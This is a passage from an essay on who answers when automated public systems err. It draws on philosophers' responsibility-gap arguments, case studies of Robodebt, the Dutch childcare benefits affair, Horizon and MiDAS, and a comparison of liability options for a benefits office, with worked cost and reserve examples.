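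Kiener's condition makes many people answerable. In one of his examples, a car's software makes it accelerate when its sensors detect a gap in the fog, and the owner has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads. The car crashes only because the two combine. The engineer and the owner are each answerable, and neither is excused by the other's part in the crash. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. Victims cannot question every engineer, tester, regulator and manager, but it seems arbitrary and unjust to single out a few of them. Someone who volunteers to take responsibility removes the injustice, because she gives others permission to question her.

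In a public office, the law has already singled out the director, and the choice is not arbitrary because she accepted the post, with its powers and its duty to report to the committee. She can still go further than the law requires, for example by writing to the claimant before anyone complains and promising to look for similar cases. An engineer at the contractor might do even more good by volunteering, because he knows things the director does not and may have no legal duty to explain anything to claimants.

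Whether this is fair to the director depends on how she is treated. Explaining the error is a modest burden if the committee will accept "we tested for this and missed it" as an honest answer. It is much less fair if she is likely to lose her post for an error she could not have prevented, or if the minister who cut her testing budget persuades her to volunteer so that she takes the blame and nobody questions him.

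The claimant needs her money. She may also want to know why the office refused her claim, and whether it has refused other people's for the same reason. The director can order the payment and a search for similar cases, which is worth more than a declaration of responsibility. But if the contract gives the director no access to the system's records, she can sincerely take responsibility and still be unable to answer the claimant's questions. It would also be unwise to rely on directors to volunteer, since they are likely to be least willing after the worst errors. A legislature can solve this by making the duty to answer a condition of the job, as long as the director also gets the information she needs.

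### Gaps that organisations create

Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI need not make responsibility disappear in a bureaucracy. They call a structure that lets responsibility disappear an "ethics sink". In the cases that worry them most, people treat a machine as responsible, which hides the fact that no human is. They argue that ethics sinks result from design decisions about both the software and the organisation that uses it.

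Bureaucracies have long shifted responsibility on purpose. Officials give up much of their freedom to act on their own convictions, and in exchange they carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. The public can accept this bargain because the officials' superiors, and ultimately elected politicians, answer for the results. When software takes over an official's work, somebody has to make sure that a person still answers for its decisions. The office can arrange this through its contracts, records and job descriptions, but it may neglect to do so.

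Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy: lines of human accountability must be clear and just, people must be able to verify that the system works correctly, and the system must not make the bureaucracy less faithful to legislation or less able to provide long-term stability. Holding the caseworker with thirty seconds per file accountable would not be just by their standard, because they require accountable people to have real discretion. On stability, they cite research suggesting that officials' differing moral outlooks protect a bureaucracy, because some officials will question a bad instruction or report it. Among several dozen caseworkers, one might well have protested about the back-pay refusals.

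Schmitz and Bryson want people to regard any design that allows an ethics sink as evidently negligent. If they are right, Matthias's gap would arise much less often, because somebody would usually be at fault for how the office was set up, even if nobody could have foreseen the error. For example, a director who signed a contract that denied her access to the system's records could not later plead that nobody could see what it was doing.

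Their case depends on people being able to check a system's results without understanding its workings. They say that this will always be feasible in a bureaucracy as long as people can read the laws it takes in and the results it produces. This seems too optimistic. Hardly anyone can tell whether an interest rate decision was right, even though anyone can read it. Good design can ensure that somebody explains the decision, but it can't ensure that anybody would have recognised a mistake.

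An office's design can also come from many people's decisions. A finance ministry caps the office's budget. A procurement unit reuses a standard contract with a secrecy clause. One director closes the team that reviewed refusals, and five years later another buys the system. Together they produce a badly designed office that nobody designed as a whole, so the committee again faces the problem of many hands. This version of the problem is easier to prevent than the machine's own errors, because parliament can require a named person to approve the whole arrangement, including the contract and the staffing, before the system decides its first claim.

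## Who answered when public algorithms failed

Judging whether anyone was to blame for a machine's error requires finding out what people knew at the time. Inquiries and courts have established much of this for four failures of public algorithms: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, and MiDAS, which accused unemployed people in Michigan of fraud.

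### Robodebt

Australians on income support reported their earnings every fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began the scheme that became known as Robodebt, to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Software compared people's reports with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and a person could not prove their earnings, which often required payslips several years old, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from that. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the department's use of this "income averaging" was inaccurate and unlawful.

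Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit is worth A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400. A woman works from July to December and earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. In January she starts a course, stops working and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year. She truthfully reports no earnings and is entitled to every payment. But her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, so the software calculates:

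average income = 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

reduction = 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = A$300 a fortnight

debt = 13 × 300 = A$3,900

She owes nothing. The department also added a 10 per cent recovery fee to many debts, which would raise hers to A$4,290.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who claimed benefits all year and earned A$800 every second fortnight should have had his benefits reduced by A$2,600, but his average income is exactly A$400 a fortnight, so the calculation gives no reduction. A department that looked only at the total owed might therefore have found that total plausible even though most of the individual debts were wrong.

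Income averaging works for people with steady earnings, but few benefit recipients have them. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

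The government had good reason to know this. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which made benefits policy, advised in 2014 that averaging would not fit the legislation. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, though he told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had thought at the time officials couldn't possibly have done it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says a tribunal also rejected averaging in numerous cases. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level and the government did not appeal them, so each decision corrected only one person's debt.

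In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated by averaging was invalid, and it stopped raising debts on that basis alone. It later refunded about A$750 million and settled a class action for A$112 million, or less than A$280 per person affected. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 thought the evidence pointed to a massive blunder rather than a conspiracy.

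That evidence was incomplete. The Royal Commission, which began work in 2022, could compel people to testify and hand over documents. It heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The claimants used what it uncovered to reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The victims' losses were the same as in 2021, but the commission had used its greater powers to find out what officials knew.

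Consequences for individuals came slowly. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled about whether the proposal needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission could not punish anyone, so in a sealed chapter it referred six people to other bodies. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct. Agencies could reprimand, fine or demote only those who still worked for them.

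The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate, partly because it could not impose a sanction or give victims a remedy, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. It reversed that decision after an inspector criticised its head for taking part despite a conflict of interest. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, reports findings of serious corrupt conduct against two people. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The commission cleared the other four people, including Morrison.

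The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. Their key admissions to the commission could not be used in a criminal court. Forcing people to answer questions can help one forum explain what happened but make it harder for another to punish them. That may be a reasonable trade, since the public learned far more from the inquiries than it had from the department. It didn't satisfy Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 when the benefits agency took it from her bank account without warning in 2017. In Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), she used those words to describe the lack of criminal charges. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* also objects that the commission questioned all its witnesses in private.

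### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a risk classification model to choose which childcare benefit applications officials should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm that gave each application a score between 0 and 1 and treated a foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials examined the high-scoring applications but had no information about why the scores were high.

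Most of the damage came from how the tax administration then reclaimed money. Suppose a family received €12,000 towards childcare that cost €13,000 and had to pay the remaining €1,000 itself. If it could prove only €800 of its own payments, a proportionate rule would have reclaimed a few hundred euros at most, but the tax administration demanded all €12,000. It also demanded full repayment over missing signatures and other small mistakes. It refused payment plans to many parents because it had labelled them fraudulent or grossly negligent, and some lost their homes.

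The officials believed that the law required these demands. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, shared that reading for years, until October 2019. Families who did find a lawyer and appeal therefore often lost, even though an independent forum examined their cases individually.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, advised in an internal memo that the administration had treated one group of several hundred parents wrongly and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation that August. The administration did not follow Palmen's advice, and parliament saw the memo only in 2020.

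In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers and officials, but also the administrative courts and parliament, which had demanded a hard line on fraud. In January 2021, prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration, and the cabinet resigned later that month. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, stayed on as caretaker and formed another government a year later.

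The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021, mainly for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In April 2022 it fined the administration another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Such fines record that a public body broke the law, but they move money from one part of the state to another, and no official had to pay any part of these two.

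The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and more to those who could show greater losses. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied and the government had recognised more than 40,000. Assessing individual losses was so slow that officials expected the work to continue into 2027. In December 2024, Palmen, who had recommended compensation seven years earlier, became the junior minister in charge of it.

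### Horizon

The Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters owned the branches and ran them as small businesses, and the Post Office held them liable for any money missing from the accounts. Unlike the Robodebt software, which correctly carried out a bad rule, Horizon malfunctioned. In October 2015 a subpostmistress in the Scottish village of Dalmellington tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. When the screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu found more than a hundred similar incidents from the previous five years.

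Subpostmasters who could not explain such shortfalls often paid them from their savings. The Post Office prosecuted many of the others itself, usually for theft or false accounting. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams found that British courts had convicted about 1,000 people, and that there was a real possibility that 13 suicides were connected with Horizon. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that 236 people went to prison.

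Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew the system had bugs, and that some senior people at the Post Office knew the original version could produce errors. In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known about bugs and failed to mention them in court. The Post Office did not disclose this advice to convicted subpostmasters until 2020. Paula Vennells, its former chief executive, told the inquiry she had been "too trusting", according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*.

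### The presumption that computers work

The prosecutions were easier to win because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors to show that the computer had been working correctly, but Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it served no useful purpose.

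The presumption can be right about most computers most of the time and still be unreliable for branches with a shortfall. Suppose Horizon created a false shortfall in only one branch in 10,000 each month. With 12,000 branches, that would be about 14 false shortfalls a year. If thefts caused another 14, a presumption that Horizon was right would be correct 99.99 per cent of the time for a branch picked at random, but only half the time for a branch with a shortfall. The subpostmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted all came from branches with a shortfall.

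A defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. But people can rarely get such evidence without access to the system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out. Subpostmasters had no access to Fujitsu's error logs, and many say the Post Office told them nobody else was having problems.

The UK government has blamed the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence. This is largely right, since the presumption that computers work correctly would have done less harm if the Post Office had disclosed what it knew. But the presumption also gave the Post Office a reason to stay silent. If prosecutors had needed to prove that Horizon was reliable, withholding the error logs would have weakened their case.

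Restoring the old statute might not have helped much. Prosecutors could often satisfy it with a certificate from someone responsible for the computer, and the Post Office had a Fujitsu engineer willing to vouch for Horizon. A more useful rule would require the prosecution to disclose known faults and recent changes to the software.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes devices that follow rules from probabilistic systems such as AI. A breathalyser that works as intended gives the right reading, within known limits, whereas a face-matching system that works as intended still produces some false matches. Presuming that a probabilistic system was working would therefore not settle whether its output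 was true.

In February 2026 campaigners tried to change the law through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. The amendment would have set admissibility requirements for computer evidence, according to JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). By March the government preferred to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. One member of the House of Lords objected that this left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Baroness Kidron called the plan a quick fix and asked how a person without proper access to a system could challenge its evidence.

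### Redress and prosecutions after Horizon

Alan Bates and 554 other subpostmasters sued the Post Office and won the two main judgments in 2019. The Post Office settled for £58 million, but most of that went on legal fees. The Post Office opened a wider compensation scheme in 2020, and other schemes followed. After a television drama in January 2024 turned the case into a national scandal, Parliament took the unusual step of quashing convictions by statute.

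The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the three main schemes had paid about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, and that the new Act had quashed the convictions of 611 people. But 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Fixed-sum offers took an average of 143 days against a target of 30, and cases that needed a full assessment took 450. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) blames the slow and adversarial process largely on the Post Office itself, not just on its lawyers.

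Fujitsu has accepted a moral obligation to contribute, but had paid nothing when The Justice Gap published its figures. In November 2026, news of its contribution was still due "very soon", according to a headline collected by NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

The police investigation had led to no charges by the end of November 2026. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that detectives were focusing on 15 people and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. They hoped to give prosecutors their files by late 2027 or early 2028, more than 12 years after the last of these convictions. Money was one reason for the delay. The Home Office had given the investigation £3.2 million between 2023 and the spring of 2026. By comparison, Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports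 that the publicly owned Post Office had paid a single law firm £86 million. The Home Office added £8.5 million in September. The inquiry's final report, which should say who was to blame, was due in early 2027, according to UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*.

### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant an online questionnaire. Many people never saw it, because they had stopped claiming and no longer checked their accounts with the agency. If a claimant didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS treated the silence as evidence of a deliberate lie and issued a finding of fraud, and no official had to review the file.

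Some of the conflicts came from a calculation much like Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in six weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in each week of her claim.

The agency demanded the benefits back, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount of the benefits, and could collect the money by taking wages and tax refunds. It accused Grant Bauserman of fraud in 2014, demanded nearly $20,000 and seized his tax refunds. It later withdrew the accusation.

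The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in August 2015, after claimants had sued it in a federal court. It then reviewed its old cases. The first 22,427 automated findings that it checked turned out to be wrong in 93 per cent of cases. Robert Charette, writing in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, gives the figures for the completed review:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings of fraud | Wrong on review |
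| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Across the two groups, about 44,000 accusations were false, or 70 per cent of the total. Cases involving a person still had an error rate of 44 per cent, which is far too high, so adding a person did not make the process safe. The table does not show how much human involvement helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case.

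The errors brought the agency money. The fund that received its penalties grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The agency's accounts looked better the more people it accused, though this doesn't prove that anyone wanted false findings.

Bauserman and two others sued the state in 2015. The agency argued that they had sued too late and that the state did not have to pay damages for breaching its own constitution unless a statute allowed it. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit ran from the day the agency took a person's money, not from the day it sent a notice. In July 2022, seven years after the suit began, the court ruled four to three that people could claim damages, beyond a refund, for a breach of their constitutional right to due process. The state settled for $20 million that October. It had already refunded about $21 million and moved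 the agency's director to another post.

### Whether the errors were unknowable

| | Robodebt | Childcare benefits | Horizon | MiDAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What went wrong | Annual income spread over fortnights | Full repayment demanded for small mistakes | False shortfalls treated as proof of theft | Silence treated as proof of fraud |
| Clear warning | Government lawyers, 2014 | Internal lawyer and ombudsman, 2017 | Fujitsu's own staff, and a barrister in 2013 | Claimants' lawsuit, 2015 |
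| Practice ended | 2019 | 2019 | 2015 | 2015 |
| Consequences for individuals | Breaches of conduct, two findings of corruption | Cabinet resigned | Police investigation, no charges by November 2026 | Director moved |
| Compensation | A$587 million, besides refunds | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent | £1.44 billion by January 2026 | $20 million, besides refunds |

All of these errors could have been discovered. Anyone with a payslip could have checked a Robodebt calculation by hand, and a few phone calls to claimants would have revealed what was wrong with MiDAS. The evidence that senior people knew and carried on is strongest for Robodebt and Horizon. It is weaker for Michigan, where the agency stopped within two years, and for the Dutch courts, which seem to have sincerely misread the law.

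But it can be misleading to say "they knew" about a whole organisation. A lawyer in one Australian department knew that averaging was unlawful, while officials in another department were sending out the letters. A Fujitsu engineer knew about a bug that the subpostmaster in court had never heard of. Many people were involved in each of the four cases, and most of those doing the work probably knew only their own part. This does not excuse all of them. Withnell and Wilson made the problem worse by misleading the people who were trying to put the parts together, and the Dutch administration made it worse by keeping Palmen's memo from parliament.

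All four public bodies also made the accused person prove that the computer was wrong. Australians had to find old payslips, Dutch parents had to document every payment, subpostmasters had to explain figures that they could not inspect, and people in Michigan had to answer a message that they had not seen. When somebody failed, the organisation counted the case in its statistics as a debt or fraud discovered, whether or not the computer was right. It could then cite the number of debts as a sign that the system worked.

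Individual appeals did not stop the errors. The Australian tribunal repeatedly ruled correctly on single debts, but the department kept sending debt letters. The errors stopped only when a forum examined many cases together or when a ruling threatened the whole scheme.

### Whether the right people answered

Most of the people who answered in public could have prevented only part of the harm, or none of it. The Dutch cabinet resigned over a policy that had developed under several governments. Rutte had led those governments since 2010, so he was a more appropriate person to answer for it than most of his colleagues, but he kept his job. The Australian ministers who agreed to the second Robodebt settlement belonged to the party that had been in opposition while the scheme ran. So far, British taxpayers have paid for the Horizon failure without any contribution from the system's supplier.

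Leaving a later government to answer for an earlier one's failure is less unfair when it comes to compensation, because a victim needs somebody who can pay, and a government can pay whether or not its present ministers did anything wrong. But it weakens the incentive to prevent the next failure. An official who expects to have retired by the time successors pay with public money has little personal reason to stop a scheme that is meeting its savings target.

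The people who could most easily have stopped the harm were often in the middle of the organisation, senior enough to see legal advice or error reports but not prominent enough for a parliament to know their names. The inquiries eventually reached some of them. The finding against Withnell came eleven years after his conduct, and by then the most a forum could do was publish what he had done.

Once investigators had the documents, they could usually say who had approved a rule or ignored a warning, so the computer did not hide the responsible people in the way Matthias feared learning machines would. The obstacle was getting the documents. In all four countries, the public body's first account of what it was doing was wrong or incomplete, and victims had to rely on courts, journalists or an inquiry to correct it.

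### Fixed rules and systems that learn

Robodebt, Horizon and MiDAS mostly followed fixed rules that people had written. Only the Dutch risk model learned from data, and even there a human-written rule about repayment caused most of the losses. These cases are therefore good evidence of how public bodies treat errors they could have found, but they offer little evidence of how often a modern AI system makes errors nobody could have found.

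One worked example can show that a fixed rule fails in every case of the same kind. Anyone who sees why averaging fails for one student knows it will fail for others. When a learned model wrongly flags a student, the reason may be a combination of twenty facts about him, and the model may not make the same mistake with the next student. Warnings about such a model will usually be vaguer, so an official who ignores one has a better excuse than the officials in Canberra had.

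The record of famous scandals also can't show that someone always knows about a system's errors, because inquiries investigate only failures that somebody has discovered. If a system has been making subtle mistakes for ten years and nobody has noticed, no inquiry has examined it.

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used machine learning to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and investigated people with high scores. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* obtained the model and published their analysis in 2023. The model used 315 pieces of information, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance and motivation. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations, which were not a fair sample of recipients, and it was little better at finding fraud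 than random selection.

No written rule in Rotterdam said that single mothers were suspicious, so lawyers had no rule to challenge. People under investigation did not know that a model's score had selected them, so they could not complain about it. But Rotterdam's own audit office warned in 2021 that the model might be biased, and the city suspended it that year. No minister resigned, and there was no compensation scheme, partly because it is very hard to tell which people the city would not have investigated if it had used a better model.

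Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with a system called Smart Check, which picked out welfare applications for closer examination. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, the city chose a model that people could read, limited it to 15 pieces of information and consulted outside experts. Tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged too many people with a migrant background, so the city adjusted the training data. In a three-month pilot on real applications in 2023, the adjusted model instead wrongly flagged too many women and Dutch nationals, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The alderman responsible for welfare ended the project after seeing these results.

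## Ways to assign responsibility when the decision-maker cannot be fully verified

Amsterdam's alderman could cancel Smart Check because the pilot had shown that it did not work. A system that tests well is a harder case. The office has good reason to use it, but nobody can show that all its decisions are correct, so somebody will probably be wronged eventually. A legislature can settle in advance who answers when that happens. It has five main options, which it can combine.

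| Who answers | Who explains | Who pays | What it encourages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The office holder, for every outcome | The director | The office, and the director with her career | Looking for errors, or hiding them |
| The official who approved the system, for that choice | That official | That official, if she skipped reasonable steps | Testing and keeping records before launch |
| The state, without proof of fault | Nobody, unless a statute says so | Taxpayers | Fewer errors, if the office feels the cost |
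| The supplier, by contract or statute | The supplier's engineers, if the contract requires it | The supplier, as far as its money goes | Better software at a higher price |
| An independent evaluator, for its certificate | The evaluator | The evaluator or its insurer | Careful tests and cautious certificates |

### The director, or whoever approved the system

If the director, as office holder, answers for every outcome, claimants and the committee always know whom to ask. She also has a reason to find errors before journalists do. This works well if she only has to explain errors, but badly if she is punished for them. Even a good system that made 20 wrong decisions a year would expose her to punishment every two or three weeks, however carefully she had tested it. She could protect herself only by hiding errors or refusing the job.

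Under the second option, an official is answerable for approving the system and for taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. British banking has worked this way since 2016. After the financial crisis, regulators had found it hard to penalise senior bankers because nobody could establish who had been in charge of what. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank must now give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can penalise her only if it shows that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament had wanted managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped this requirement before it took effect.

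One case under the regime closely resembles the purchase of a benefits system. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers could not use their accounts afterwards. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had not made sure the bank properly checked its supplier's assurances of readiness.

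Under a similar rule, the director of the benefits office could defend herself with evidence that she tested the system and checked it later. If it still made a mistake, she would have to explain the mistake but could keep her post.

The weakness of this option is that officials can use paperwork alone to show they took reasonable steps. A thick file of test reports protects an official even if nobody read them. The official may also have left the post by the time anyone discovers the error. And if she did take reasonable steps, the claimant gets an explanation but no money from her, so somebody else has to pay.

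### The state, the supplier and the evaluator

The state can compensate people without asking whether anyone was at fault. The United States has done this for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, through a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. Claimants do not have to prove negligence. For some listed injuries whose symptoms began within a set time, they do not have to prove that the vaccine was the cause either. A fund for wrong benefit decisions could be simpler, because anyone with the true facts can check a refusal against the statute.

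Such a fund can reduce the office's incentive to fix errors. The claimant receives her money, nobody asks why the system refused her, and it goes on refusing others. Paying claimants from the office's own budget would help, but perhaps less than it would with a company. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that governments respond to votes rather than money, so making them pay damages may do little to change their behaviour. If he is right, the office should also have to tell parliament how many payments it made and what caused each error.

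Under the fourth option, the contract might require the contractor to pay £5,000 for every wrong decision. This would give the contractor, which is often best placed to repair the system, a strong reason to do so. But the contractor would also raise its price or insist on a cap. Another difficulty is what the economist Steven Shavell, in 1986, called the judgment-proof problem. If the system wrongly refused 2,000 claims over back pay, the contractor would owe £10 million, but a contractor with only £2 million would have no financial reason to prevent errors beyond the first 400. The contractor could also argue that the errors were the office's fault, since it trained the system on the office's old decisions.

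Statutory liability does not depend on what the office negotiated. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, but not for purely financial losses. A woman who wrongly lost three months of income support therefore could not use it to recover the money.

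The evaluator is in an odd position because it neither built the system nor chose to use it. The French company PIP sold breast implants secretly filled with industrial silicone. A German firm, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP's quality controls after inspections it announced in advance. PIP went bankrupt, so patients sued the certifier. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products, though it must act on signs that something is wrong. German courts rejected one patient's claim, but a French appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2021.

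The patients and the certifier disagreed about what the certificate had promised. Audits of public algorithms raise the same uncertainty. Loi and Spielkamp compared 16 guideline documents on AI in public administration and concluded that the debate needs more clarity about what auditors are entitled to and what auditing is for.

An evaluator might certify, with 95 per cent confidence, that the benefits system makes no more than 200 wrong decisions a year. The evaluator can be honest and still be wrong, so it would be fairer to hold it responsible for its method, including how it drew the sample and whether its staff could recognise an error. An evaluator that had to pay for every wrong decision would probably refuse to certify anything, but one with no responsibility would have little to lose by being lenient, especially if the contractor chose and paid it.

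### Why proof of fault is a weak basis

These options differ in whether anyone has to prove fault. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares the two kinds of rule. Under negligence, whoever causes harm pays only if they took too little care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were.

Suppose the benefits system makes 200 wrong decisions a year, each of which does £5,000 of harm. A careful second look at refusals would cost £300,000 a year and halve the number of errors. It would prevent £500,000 of harm, so the office ought to do it. Whether doing it also saves the office money depends on the rule and on what claimants can prove:

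| Rule | Yearly cost without the second look | Yearly cost with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence, and courts always notice its absence | £1,000,000 | £300,000 |
| Negligence, and claimants can prove its absence one time in five | £200,000 | £300,000 |
| Strict liability | £1,000,000 | £800,000 |

A negligence rule works if courts can see how much care the office took. If they usually can't, the office saves money by taking too little. This is a realistic worry with a machine-learning system, because a court can see that a reviewer clicked "checked" on 3,000 files, but not whether she read them. It also can't easily discover that the contractor ran five tests and reported only the best one. An office that fears being sued for negligence will spend its money on precautions that leave a record, whether or not they are useful. Under strict liability, the office is liable for the harm it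 causes however careful it was, so the court doesn't need to assess its care.

Shavell's other point concerns how much people do something, as opposed to how carefully. Let z be the number of claims that the office sends to the system, x what it spends on care for each claim, and h(x) the expected harm per claim, which falls as the office spends more. Let B(z) be what the office saves by automating z claims. Society's gain is

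B(z) − z(x + h(x))

An office that takes the required care pays no damages under a negligence rule. It therefore chooses the number of claims, z, that maximises B(z) − zx, the benefit of using the system minus the cost of care. Because this leaves out the harm, the office sends too many claims to the system. Under strict liability, the office also pays for the harm, h(x) per claim, so its interest matches society's.

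For example, suppose the system saves £5 per claim and a wrong decision does £5,000 of harm. On claims with foreign income, the system is wrong one time in 50, even after every reasonable precaution, and caseworkers are wrong one time in 200. The expected harm is then £100 per claim with the system and £25 with a caseworker, so the office would cause £75 of extra harm to save £5. Under negligence, it may still use the system for these claims, because it has been careful and owes nothing. If it had to pay for every wrong decision, it would leave them to caseworkers.

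A court could find that using the system for such claims was itself careless. Shavell thought courts seldom judge how much of an activity is reasonable, because they would have to weigh all its benefits. That probably applies more to how many miles somebody drives than to how a public office uses a system, because the office's records show which claims went to the system. Strict liability's advantage in discouraging excessive use is therefore likely to be smaller here than in his original examples.

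Strict liability also has to cover caseworkers' mistakes. In the earlier example, a system makes 20 wrong decisions a year where caseworkers made 150. If the office pays automatically for the machine's errors but only for proven negligence by caseworkers, the machine costs it £100,000 a year in compensation and the caseworkers may cost it almost nothing. The office would then have a financial reason to keep the caseworkers, which would mean 130 more wrong decisions a year.

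### How much money to set aside

A state that promises to pay needs an estimate of the bill. If the director has tested 3,000 cases without finding an error, the bound from that sample is 200 wrong decisions a year. At £5,000 each, she needs a reserve of up to

200 × £5,000 = £1,000,000 a year

After 30,000 clean cases, the bound falls to 20 wrong decisions and the reserve to £100,000. Both figures are upper limits. Her best estimate after 3,000 clean cases was about 67 wrong decisions, or roughly £333,000.

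The extra testing would take 4,500 hours. At £30 an hour, it would cost £135,000 and free £900,000 for the office to spend elsewhere. But testing alone does not help claimants. If the system really makes 15 wrong decisions a year, it does £75,000 of harm a year both before and after the extra tests. Testing reduces uncertainty about the harm, but the harm falls only if the tests reveal a fault and somebody fixes it, or if the office stops using the system for the claims it gets wrong.

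The reserve can also be badly wrong in either direction. If reviewers miss half of the errors, the upper limit doubles to £2 million. If back pay never appeared in the test files, the true bill could be £10 million. But if only 10 of 200 wronged claimants appeal, the office will pay £50,000 and may conclude that it set aside far too much, even though the other 190 have each lost £5,000 without compensation. The office should therefore use some of the reserve to look for wronged claimants who have not appealed.

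### Limits on what the machine may decide

A legislature can also reduce the harm each error does, which is often cheaper than reducing the number of errors. Suppose a caseworker reviews every refusal within two weeks and the office pays any arrears immediately. A wrongly refused claimant might then have to borrow money for two weeks, at a cost of perhaps £300, instead of losing her flat. Two hundred such errors would do £60,000 of harm, less than the £100,000 done by 20 errors at £5,000 each. This works only if the office can reverse the decision and the caseworker notices the mistake.

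A right to appeal to a person works only if that person can change the result. Since November 2025, an algorithm in Australia has determined how much home support older people receive and how long they wait for it. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains that a professional assesses the person's needs but is not allowed to replace the algorithm's result, even if it seems clinically inappropriate. One family complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

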